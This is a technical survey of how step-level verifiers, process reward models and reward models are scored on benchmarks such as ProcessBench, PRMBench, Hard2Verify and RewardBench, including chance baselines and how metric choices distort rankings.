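A verifier that flips a coin to decide whether a solution has an error and, if so, picks one of its n steps at random is right on 1/2 of the correct solutions and 1/(2n) of the faulty ones. Its balanced F1 is therefore 1/(n + 1), or 10% with nine steps, which is about the average for faulty olympiad-level solutions. A score of 30% is then three times the chance level, though a reader used to yes-or-no tests, where chance is 50%, might take it to be worse than chance.

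A guesser that flags three-quarters of the solutions instead of half raises its nine-step score to 12.5%. Errors also cluster in the early steps, so some positions are better guesses than others. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing by position alone can locate the first wrong step in at most 19.3% of faulty solutions in GSM8K, 18.9% in MATH and 22.5% in Omni-MATH. A guesser that matched the Omni-MATH maximum and flagged about two-thirds of all solutions would have a balanced F1 of about 21% without reading any mathematics. Three of the six PRMs in the original ProcessBench tests scored lower than this on Omni-MATH, and a fourth scored about the same.

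The same paper tested whether language models beat the positional ceiling at locating the first error when every solution is faulty. With 200 solutions per subset, Qwen2.5-7B named the right step 52.0% of the time on GSM8K, 38.0% on MATH and 33.0% on Omni-MATH. Mistral-Small-24B did slightly worse on each. Both models beat that ceiling, but only by about ten points on Omni-MATH.

### Turning step scores into an index

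A critic model can write the index of the first wrong step directly. A PRM scores each step, so its scores have to be converted into an index. The usual method is to take the first step whose score falls below a cut-off, or to output −1 if none does. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.5. Moving the cut-off trades accuracy on solutions that contain an error against accuracy on correct ones. For two PRMs, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best balanced F1 on GSM8K.

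Because the rule stops at the first low score, a false alarm before the real error makes the answer wrong. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of correct steps, independently, and catches 80% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy on single steps is 87.5%. It accepts a correct nine-step solution with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%. If a faulty solution goes wrong at its fourth step, the PRM correctly identifies that step with probability 0.95³ × 0.80, or 69%. Its balanced F1 on such solutions is therefore about 66%. With 14 steps, it would accept only 49% of correct solutions. This makes scores hard to compare across benchmarks whose solutions differ in length.

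Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use the step scores differently. If pₖ is the probability that step k is correct given that the earlier steps are, then:

P(first error at step k) = p₁ × … × pₖ₋₁ × (1 − pₖ)

P(no error) = p₁ × … × pₙ

For the egg solution, with its step scores of 0.98, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.85, this gives a 69% chance that the first error is at the second step and a 20% chance that there is no error. A verifier can then output the most probable outcome, as the baseline in their experiments does. This rule can give a different answer from a cut-off, so the same PRM could be graded differently under the two rules. If ten steps each score 0.8, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts the solution. But the probability that all ten are correct is only 11%, and the most probable outcome is an error at the first step, at 20%.

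### What an exact match leaves out

A verifier that places the error one step too late gets no credit, just like one that misses it entirely. Human annotators often differ by a step too. In an 18-solution pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error 85.9% of the time, on the exact step 43.4% of the time, and to within one step 64.3% of the time. ProcessBench removes many of these disagreements by requiring three matching labels, but a verifier that picks a step next to the labelled one may still have identified the right mistake.

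The right index also depends on what counts as an error. Under the annotation rules in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a plausible claim isn't false just because its proof is missing, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if the solution needs it. If a solution skips a necessary proof at step 3 and miscalculates at step 5, its first error is at step 5 under the first rule and at step 3 under ProcessBench's.

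Exact match also treats flagging a step too early the same as passing over the first error. *LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the ProcessBench task to 3,595 solutions in science and logic and counts these mistakes separately. Two PRMs, Universal-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, locate similar shares of the errors, about 24% and 27%. But Universal-PRM-7B flags a step too early in 34.4% of faulty solutions, compared with 16.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The Qwen model more often passes over the error, in 56.7% of cases compared with 41.2%. When a verifier is used to filter whole solutions, a faulty solution flagged too early is still correctly rejected, but one with no flag is accepted.

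Some early flags occur when a solution takes a detour that looks wrong and then recovers. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM that also reads the steps after the one it is judging. Without those later steps, it located 49.2% of first errors, put 37.6% in the wrong place and missed 13.2%. With them, the share in the wrong place fell to 15.7%.

Under ProcessBench's rule, errors after the first don't count. *ProJudge* (2025), a benchmark of scientific problems with text and images, includes solutions with as many as eight wrong steps. A verifier that found the first and accepted the other seven would still get full marks. This matters if someone wants to repair the solution or reward each step separately, but not if they plan to discard everything after the first error.

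### Scores in 2024 and 2026

In the original 2024 tests, the best critic models did much better than the PRMs, especially on hard problems. The score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini fell only from 93.2% on GSM8K to 82.4% on Omni-MATH, while Skywork-PRM-7B's fell from 70.8% to 21.0%. Zheng and colleagues had trained the best of the six PRMs themselves, using the human labels in PRM800K.

The table gives the average of the four subset scores, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 in each of the other subsets. The 2026 figures come from Sun and colleagues, except the one for GPRM-14B, which comes from Zhang and colleagues.

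| Verifier | Kind | Year of test | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Critic | 2024 | 87.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 2024 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 2024 | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 2024 | 56.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 2024 | 42.1% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 2024 | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with thinking | Critic | 2026 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | Critic | 2026 | 81.0% |
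| GPT-5.5, with thinking | Critic | 2026 | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 2026 | 78.3% |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 2026 | 77.8% |
| GPRM-14B | PRM | 2026 | 75.8% |

Zheng and colleagues' 2024 description of the open model QwQ-32B-Preview as competitive with GPT-4o needs a caveat. QwQ's score, almost ten points higher in the table, comes from a majority vote over eight answers, while GPT-4o answered once. When QwQ also gave a single answer, choosing the most probable token each time, its average was 49.1%, well below GPT-4o's.

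PRMs have improved a great deal since then. No 2026 score in the table reaches o1-mini's 87.9%, but this is weak evidence that critics have stopped improving, because scores from different papers aren't closely comparable. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, for example, scores 58.0% in the original tests, with majority voting, and 52.6% in Sun and colleagues' tests. That 5.4-point difference is larger than the 3.5 points between o1-mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 2026 tests also leave out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

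Sun and colleagues tested models with and without thinking before answering. Thinking helped small models most. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 54.1% to 73.6%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 83.4% to 84.4%.

Skill at finding errors in mathematics doesn't carry over fully to other subjects. On the science and logic solutions in LSR-Ben, Gemini 3.8 Flash averages 64.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B only 37.4%. Part of the drop may come from length, since these solutions average 13.7 steps, against 7.1 in ProcessBench. But length can't explain why the PRM lost about twice as many points as Gemini on the same solutions. Most of the PRMs in the comparison, including this one, were trained only on mathematics.

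### MR-Score: adding the reason for the error

A verifier can name the right step for the wrong reason, so *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also requires an explanation. The benchmark has 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems and variations on them, 1,428 correct and 1,571 incorrect, all written by the model MetaMath-7B. The verifier first judges whether the solution is correct. If it judges the solution incorrect, it must also name the first wrong step and explain the mistake. The explanation counts only if the verdict and the step are both right.

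MR-Score combines the three parts:

MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, Matthews correlation) + w₂ × step accuracy + w₃ × reason accuracy

Step accuracy is the share of all incorrect solutions for which the verifier correctly identifies the first wrong step, and reason accuracy is the share for which it also gives an acceptable explanation. The published scores fit weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

The verdict part uses Matthews correlation because many of the models accepted or rejected nearly everything. Such a model gets a correlation near 0, whereas a balanced accuracy near 50% would add to its total score. Youden's J would also have solved this problem.

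Scoring the reason as well as the location separates verifiers that locate errors about equally often. In hand-marked results, Claude 2 located 331 of 1,573 errors and a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for the task located 327. But Claude 2 gave an acceptable reason in 185 cases and the Llama model in only 99. The Llama model may have located the other 228 errors partly by luck, or by detecting that something was wrong without identifying what. A user who wants to correct the solution would get much more help from Claude 2.

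The weights are harder to defend. Zeng and colleagues chose them to spread the models' scores apart, taking into account how hard each part is and how far automatic marking of the reasons differs from hand marking. A wide spread makes a ranking easier to read, but it doesn't show that the higher-ranked verifier is more useful.

The choice affects one of their main findings, that the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 performs about as well as Qwen1.5-72B, which is almost twenty times its size.

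| | Phi-3 | Qwen1.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (TPR) | 11.3% | 83.7% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.204 | 0.420 |
| Step accuracy | 32.9% | 19.1% |
| Reason accuracy | 18.0% | 13.5% |
| MR-Score | 22.9% | 20.9% |
| The same three parts, equally weighted | 23.8% | 24.9% |
| Balanced F1 | 16.8% | 31.1% |

Phi-3 rejects almost nine in ten correct solutions. Of the score's three parts, only the Matthews correlation penalises this, and it has the smallest weight. Qwen would score slightly higher than Phi-3 if the parts were weighted equally, and it scores much higher on balanced F1. GPT-4-Turbo leads on all three parts, so it ranks first whatever the weights.

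Marking the explanations is also difficult, because the same mistake can be described in many ways. Zeng and colleagues tried GPT-4-Turbo as the marker, and it agreed with human experts in 82% of 1,668 cases. When it was wrong, it was usually too generous. It credited the fine-tuned Llama model with 139 acceptable reasons instead of 99, although this raised the model's MR-Score only from 10.5% to 11.8%. With automatic marking, half the weight of the score depends on another verifier's judgement. Zeng and colleagues encourage companies that can afford human marking to publish hand-marked results.

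## How is a verdict on every step scored?

A first-error score ignores later mistakes, which also matter for repairing a solution and for training. In training, a PRM can give a model a separate reward for each step, so a wrong verdict on any step produces a wrong reward. For this reason, *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tests verifiers on problems with text and images, scores all errors as well as the first.

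The verifier usually labels each step right or wrong, and the steps of all solutions are then pooled into one two-by-two table. Wrong steps are usually the minority, so plain accuracy on steps favours a verifier that accepts nearly everything. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, for example, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) count 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K as correct, although only 14.2% of its solutions are correct throughout. The benchmark also needs a rule for steps that inherit an earlier error.

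### Steps that inherit an error

In the egg solution, steps 3 and 4 rest on the mistake in step 2. If a benchmark judges each step on its own, only step 2 is wrong, but if it counts everything built on an error as wrong, so are steps 3 and 4. A verifier that flags only step 2 gets a perfect score under the first rule. Under the second, it has caught one of three wrong steps, a TNR of 33%.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict rule. Its instructions to annotators give the example of a solution that states 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. The addition is right, but annotators must mark the second step wrong because it relies on the first. The rule is strict because a solution in a mathematics competition must be entirely correct to earn full marks.

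PRMBench's labels are much more lenient. Its solutions average 13.4 steps and first go wrong at about the eighth, but only 2.1 steps are labelled wrong, so most steps after the first error count as right. That is sometimes reasonable, because a redundant step does not invalidate the steps after it. But the labels depend on how GPT-4o rewrote each solution, and some are debatable. In one example from Song and colleagues, the problem needs a product of sines, and GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for their sum. A later statement that the detour does not help is true, but it is also labelled wrong.

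A critic model's prompt can state the rule, as Pandit and colleagues' prompt does. PRMs get no such instructions and follow whatever convention their training labels used, so a PRM's low score on a strictly labelled benchmark may partly reflect a different definition of a wrong step.

### PRMBench and PRMScore

PRMBench has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels, and it sorts the inserted errors into three categories. The table shows how people, the critic model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored in each category.

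| Category | What it tests | People | Gemini | Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Catching redundant steps and circular reasoning | 81.0 | 66.2 | 54.6 |
| Soundness | Catching false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied where they do not hold, and confident falsehoods | 84.3 | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| Sensitivity | Catching missing conditions and subtly altered statements, and accepting correct alternative solutions | 86.0 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
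| Overall | | 83.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

The simplicity and sensitivity scores need careful interpretation. A verifier has to flag redundant steps to score well on simplicity, although Song and colleagues acknowledge that these steps are not incorrect. The Qwen PRM flagged only 5.4% of them, perhaps because they were correct. The sensitivity average includes a sub-category of alternative solutions with no wrong steps, so a verifier that accepts every step gets a perfect score on it. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, prompted as a critic, scored 47.4 and 53.8 on the two sub-categories with errors and 100 on the one without, for an average of 67.1.

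The headline score combines two standard F1 scores, one with wrong steps as the class to find and one with right steps:

PRMScore = w₁ × F1 on wrong steps + w₂ × F1 on right steps

The published scores fit weights of 0.5 each. Xu and colleagues use the same weights for this formula, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* also treats the score as a plain average. Song and colleagues include F1 on right steps because a model's bias towards one verdict can distort F1 on wrong steps when it is used alone. Equal weights do not separate the models as widely as possible, although Song and colleagues write that they chose the weights for that purpose. Across the 25 models, F1 on wrong steps ranges from 9.1 to 48.4 and PRMScore only from 47.0 to 68.8, so putting all the weight on wrong steps would have spread the models further apart.

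The human score of 83.8 comes from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent, who labelled 450 cases between them. Each volunteer handled three of the nine sub-categories. The score is a useful comparison but not an upper limit, because experts might do better and some of the points the volunteers lost may be due to disputable labels.

Because PRMScore is built from standard F1 scores, it depends on the share of correct steps, here about 84%. A verifier that accepts every step gets an F1 of 91.5 on correct steps and 0 on incorrect ones, for a PRMScore of about 46. Judging each step by a coin flip scores about 43. Random guessing scores highest, at exactly 50, when it accepts steps at the same 84% rate.

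Song and colleagues use 50 as the score for random guessing and conclude that some models do worse than chance, which is too harsh for at least one of them. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B has the lowest PRMScore, 47.0, but it accepts 51.5% of right steps and rejects 61.1% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 56.3%, above the 50% expected from guessing. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B has a higher PRMScore, 54.2, but a balanced accuracy of only 54.0%, because it accepts 95.0% of right steps and rejects 13.0% of wrong ones. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B separates right steps from wrong ones slightly better, but it rejects far more steps than are wrong in the benchmark.

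The results for another PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B, are unclear. Its PRMScore is 65.1 in the main results but 36.2 in a table about bias towards positive verdicts, and the underlying error rates also differ greatly.

### A large change in errors behind a small change in score

Agrawal and colleagues designed a training method, PRISM, to make PRMs accept fewer wrong steps. It trains the PRM to score a right next step higher than a wrong one for the same partial solution. Some of the wrong steps come from later in the solution, so they make sense in themselves but appear too early. The team applied PRISM to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and tested the resulting model on PRMBench. The last two rows below are calculated from the published rates and PRMBench's mix of steps.

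| Measure | Before PRISM | After PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps accepted (FPR) | 69.3% | 47.1% |
| Right steps accepted (TPR) | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| PRMScore | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 63.0% | 70.1% |
| Plain accuracy | about 85% | about 82% |

The FPR fell by 22 points, but PRMScore rose by only 2.5. Out of 1,000 typical PRMBench steps, the retrained PRM catches about 35 more wrong steps than before but raises about 68 more false alarms. F1 on wrong steps penalises false alarms, so it rises less than the drop in FPR alone might suggest, and F1 on right steps falls slightly.

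How much better the retrained PRM is depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong step is worse, because it can steer a search or a training run towards bad reasoning, whereas rejecting a right step mostly slows it down. On that view, PRMScore is a poor measure of the improvement. But someone who has to review every flagged step by hand might prefer the original PRM.

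### Hard2Verify: three tasks from one set of labels

Most step-level benchmarks use fairly easy problems or artificial errors. Pandit and colleagues instead took 80 problems from recent olympiads and other competitions, mostly proofs with no short final answer to check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the team kept 200 after removing badly formatted ones. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labelled 1,860 steps. Each solution took about 90 minutes to grade and went through three rounds of review. A step that used a theorem counted as correct only if the theorem's conditions held and the solution applied it properly.

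The labels mark 1,080 steps (58%) as correct and 780 as wrong. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are correct at every step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

The same human labels provide the answer key for three tasks. The step-level task scores the verdict on every step. The response-level task counts a solution as correct only if every step is labelled correct, and it applies this rule to both the human labels and the verifier's. The third task is first-error localisation. For each task, Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the mean of TPR and TNR, and balanced F1, which is their harmonic mean. On the localisation task, "TNR" means the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier identifies the first wrong step.

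| Verifier | Step TPR | Step TNR | Step balanced accuracy | Step balanced F1 | Response balanced F1 | Localisation balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.35 | 78.72 | 86.53 | 85.83 | 89.52 | 69.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.15 | 78.59 | 83.37 | 83.09 | 85.46 | 52.46 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93.06 | 57.31 | 75.18 | 70.93 | 83.32 | 45.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.50 | 43.72 | 70.61 | 60.37 | 73.44 | 39.30 |
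| GPT-4.1 | 98.24 | 14.10 | 56.17 | 24.66 | 33.55 | 21.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.43 | 10.13 | 54.28 | 18.37 | 28.16 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.50 | 22.14 | 55.82 | 35.50 | 64.91 | 37.28 |

GPT-5's scores on the step-level task are similar across measures, but GPT-4.1's are not. GPT-4.1 caught about 110 of the 780 wrong steps and rejected about 19 of the 1,080 right ones. Those verdicts give a plain accuracy of 63.0%, a balanced accuracy of 56.2%, a score of 49.8 by the PRMScore formula, and a balanced F1 of 24.7%.

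Balanced F1 is the most useful of these measures for showing that GPT-4.1 misses nearly all errors, but it can also mislead. A coin flip scores 50% on it, about twice GPT-4.1's score, even though GPT-4.1's verdicts, unlike the coin's, contain some information. Skywork-PRM-7B also ranks above GPT-4.1, at 34.1%, although it accepts 74.5% of wrong steps and only 51.6% of right ones. Balanced accuracy ranks the two models more sensibly, giving Skywork-PRM-7B 38.5% and GPT-4.1 56.2%.

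### How weak verifiers fail

Weaker critics fail mostly by accepting too much. In Pandit and colleagues' ranking of critics, TNR drops towards 0 and TPR climbs towards 100% from the top to the bottom. The order roughly follows the models' ability to solve very hard problems, so the team suggests that a verifier may need some of this ability to find mistakes. In their examples, the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted two steps that looked plausible but were incomplete. One was a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input, and the other was a proof by cases that left out a case.

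The strict rule makes some low TNRs look worse than they are. The 780 wrong steps lie in 158 faulty solutions, so about 620 of them come after the first error, and a verifier that misses the first error is likely to accept the steps built on it too. GPT-4.1's low TNR still reflects a real weakness, though, because it found no wrong step in 80% of the faulty solutions.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged only 22% of wrong steps but rejected 78% of faulty solutions, since one flag is enough to reject a solution. Its first flag was often in the wrong place, and matched the first wrong step in only 28% of faulty solutions. It also rejected 44% of correct solutions. The PRMs and critics probably did not judge the same solutions, so their scores may not be directly comparable. The PRMs' published percentages fit a smaller test set, with 18 correct and 82 faulty solutions for this model.

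Raising the reasoning effort of the verifier gpt-oss-120B from low to high increased its step-level balanced F1 from 61.5% to 74.6%. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort answers brought no meaningful gain.

### Asking for labels instead of an index

A verifier can locate the first error by naming the step directly, as in ProcessBench, or by labelling every step, after which a program picks the first one marked wrong. Pandit and colleagues tried both methods with 23 critics. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 for localisation from 52.46% to 62.78% and GPT-5's from 69.72% to 75.66%, but it lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.18% to 33.55%.

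With step labels, Gemini accepted 81.0% of the correct solutions instead of 52.4%, but it located 51.3% of the first errors instead of 52.5%, so its whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Similarly, gpt-oss-20B accepted many more correct solutions but located only slightly more errors. GPT-5 improved on both measures. The team's explanation is that labelling makes a model inspect each step more closely and so find errors better, but the published rates suggest otherwise for Gemini.

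The choice of measure also affects whether the new prompt looks like an improvement. Balanced accuracy rose for 19 of the 23 critics, but balanced F1 rose for only 12. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gained 21.6 points in balanced accuracy and lost 5.7 in balanced F1. With step labels, it accepted 90.5% of correct solutions (TPR), up from 42.9%, but located only 5.7% of first errors (TNR), down from 10.1%. Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on each verifier. Such a test should compare TPR and TNR separately and allow for the small number of correct solutions, since each of the 42 accounts for 2.4 points of TPR.

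### Who wrote the solution

A verifier's score also depends on which model wrote the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. The three models that wrote the solutions were also used as verifiers, and each had its highest TNR on Claude Sonnet 4's solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini both had their lowest TNR on Gemini's solutions. A benchmark with more solutions from Claude would therefore give all three verifiers a higher TNR.

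Pandit and colleagues also compare how well the three models solve problems with how well they verify their own solutions. For each solution, they compare the share of steps that the model got right with the share that it correctly judged as right or wrong. The share judged correctly was nearly always higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. But this measure is plain accuracy, so a model that accepted all its own steps would score exactly the share that it got right. The comparison therefore shows only that the models did better than accepting every step.

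### What guessing scores on each task

In localisation, the verifier has to pick one step out of many. Hard2Verify's solutions average 9.3 steps, so the coin-flip guesser described earlier would have a balanced F1 of about 10%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 37.28%, almost four times that. Pandit and colleagues describe its score as significantly below chance because they define random guessing as a TPR and a TNR of 50%, which is the right baseline for single steps but the wrong one for localisation. Of the 29 verifiers tested, only Llama-3.3-70B and two Skywork PRMs score below 10%.

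In MPBench, Xu and colleagues give separate chance baselines for finding the first error (9.1) and finding all errors (50.0). Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles images as well as text, scores 24.8 on the first task, which is low but nearly three times the chance level. Its score of 65.2 on the second task is only about 15 points above chance.

Later work has scored Hard2Verify in other ways. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses precision and recall on wrong steps, along with coverage, the share of proofs in which the verifier catches every labelled error. Coverage is useful for repairing proofs, but a verifier that flags every step has perfect coverage, so coverage should be reported with precision. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) goes back to scoring the first error and treats picking a different step as a separate kind of mistake.

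### Three labels for tool-using agents

Labelling each step right or wrong is not always enough for agents, which are models that act through tools such as search engines or command lines. An agent may try a valid web address and get an error page, in which case the step was reasonable but achieved nothing. Some mistakes, such as deleting a file, are worse than a wrong line of algebra because the agent cannot undo them.

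*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels: +1 for a correct step that advances the task, 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, and −1 for an incorrect or harmful one. The benchmark has 8,509 labelled steps from 1,000 attempts by five models at question answering, web research, tool use and customer service. Two experts labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have swayed them. When a separate group labelled 100 attempts without these suggestions, their labels matched the originals 84.1% of the time.

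After a mistake, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves to a part of the task that the error does not affect. If the agent notices and fixes its mistake, the fix gets +1.

Fan and colleagues report two measures. StepAcc is the share of all steps on which the verifier's label matches the human one. FirstErrAcc is the share of attempts for which the verifier finds the first −1 step, or correctly finds none. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking, scored 81.6% on StepAcc and 65.8% on FirstErrAcc. The two measures correlate strongly across the 20 models (0.90), but locating the first error is usually harder than labelling steps.

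Both measures are forms of plain accuracy, so the mix of labels affects them. The published statistics suggest that a verifier that always answered +1 would have a StepAcc of roughly 63%, higher than eight of the 20 models scored. It would also get credit under FirstErrAcc for every attempt without a mistake. Neutral steps make up only about 5% of the total, so a verifier that never used the label 0 would lose little accuracy. Models judge neutral steps worst, often labelling them +1. These steps can be hard to judge because it may take several more steps to see whether a search was useful. Reporting accuracy separately for each of the three labels would show this weakness.

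Step labels can also mislead people comparing agents. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make further mistakes.

Fan and colleagues tested whether the rule for inherited errors matters in practice. Three verifiers labelled the steps in eight attempts at each web-research task, and the labels helped to choose one attempt. When the verifiers judged each step independently instead of passing errors on to dependent steps, the success rate fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking. The team concludes that the rule helps when a verifier can reliably trace which steps depend on an error. This is plausible, but the percentages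 are consistent with a test of only 53 tasks, so the largest change would be seven tasks and the rise would be two.

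## What does pairwise ranking accuracy measure?

The measures so far all need a label for whether an answer or step is right. Open-ended tasks often have no such label, so benchmarks grade reward models on preference pairs instead. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the verifier scores the better response higher.

### Why reward models learn from pairs

Ratings depend on the rater's own scale, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Comparing two items avoids this problem and is usually less work. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) notes that ranking many items directly is much harder than building the ranking from comparisons. Models may also judge better by comparing. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a reward model for robots agreed more closely with people when it compared pairs (a correlation of 0.55) than when it gave ratings (0.42).

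The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r is a response's score, then:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training maximises the probability of the preferences in the data by minimising log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) for each pair, where r is the score given to a response. This loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

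Only the difference between the two scores affects the predicted preference. Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to an egg solution that ends in 7 and 0.5 to one that ends in 8. The difference of 1.5 means an 82% chance that a person prefers the first. Scores of −3.0 and −4.5 would give the same 82%. Because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, statisticians have to fix the scale by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero.

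In reward-model training, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. The training objective doesn't make a score of 2.0 on one prompt better than a score of 1.0 on another. For the same reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single score is not a probability of being correct and needs calibration before anyone uses it as one.

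The model also simplifies human judgement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the model has no outcome for "equally good" and assumes consistent rankings. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

### What the measure counts and what it ignores

The formula is simple:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in which r(better) > r(worse)) / (all pairs)

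Every pair contains one better and one worse response, so random guessing scores 50% and there is no base rate to distort the measure. It also needs only preference labels, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives as a main reason for its popularity.

Pairwise accuracy needs a rule for ties. If people can't choose between two responses, benchmarks usually leave the pair out, so the score doesn't measure whether a verifier recognises equally good responses. If the verifier gives both responses the same score, the formula above counts that as a mistake, so a verifier that scores everything 5 gets 0% instead of 50%. Reward models rarely produce exact ties, but critics that rate responses from 1 to 10 often do. A critic that ranks 60% of pairs correctly, 10% wrongly and ties on 30% scores 60% under this formula and 75% if each tie counts as half correct.

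Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one got 4.48. A version with one wrong word, "entanglement" in place of "superposition", got 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake got 4.66. Pairwise accuracy counts the first comparison as right and the second as wrong, although under the Bradley–Terry model the correct explanation has a close to even chance of being preferred in both, at about 50% and 46%.

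Pairwise ranking accuracy also doesn't show whether either response is acceptable. Suppose a verifier scores the right and wrong solutions to an easy problem 3 and 2, and those to a hard problem −1 and −2. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But any cut-off that accepts the right solution to the hard problem also accepts the wrong solution to the easy one. The verifier can choose between solutions to the same problem but is poor at filtering solutions across problems. AUROC can reveal this weakness if the test pools scores from different problems.

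### RewardBench: the first common test

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues assembled existing prompts and responses into RewardBench, a benchmark with five sections. The last column of the table gives the scores of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which ranked first at the time.

| Section | Pairs | Typical comparison | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer against a weak model's | 96.9 |
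| Chat Hard | 456 | A proper answer against a polished one that misses the question | 76.8 |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful answer, or a helpful answer against a needless refusal | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a version with an error | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets | About 17,200 | Pairs from older preference collections | 74.3 |

The overall score averages the sections, with Prior Sets at half weight because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. ArmoRM's overall score was 89.0. Chat and Reasoning count equally, so a Chat pair has on average four times the weight of a Reasoning pair. Within Reasoning, the 447 mathematics pairs together count as much as the 984 code pairs.

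In most Chat pairs, a strong model wrote the better answer and a much weaker model wrote the worse one, so a verifier can choose correctly by recognising the strong model's style. The mathematics pairs compare reference solutions written by people with faulty solutions written by models, so style can reveal the correct choice there too. High scores on these pairs are therefore weak evidence that a verifier can find errors. Researchers still report RewardBench results, as in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), although that paper swaps the sizes of the Safety and Reasoning sections.

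### RM-Bench: substance against style

RM-Bench mostly avoids this shortcut, because the two responses to a prompt usually come from the same model. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the correct and the incorrect response in plainer styles, so each has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the chat domain, the concise versions average 40 tokens (pieces of words) and the formatted ones more than 400.

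Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which form three groups:

- **Easy:** the correct response has the richer style.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect response has the richer style.

A verifier that always preferred the response with the richer style would score 100% on easy pairs, 0% on hard pairs and around chance (50%) on normal pairs.

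| Verifier | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
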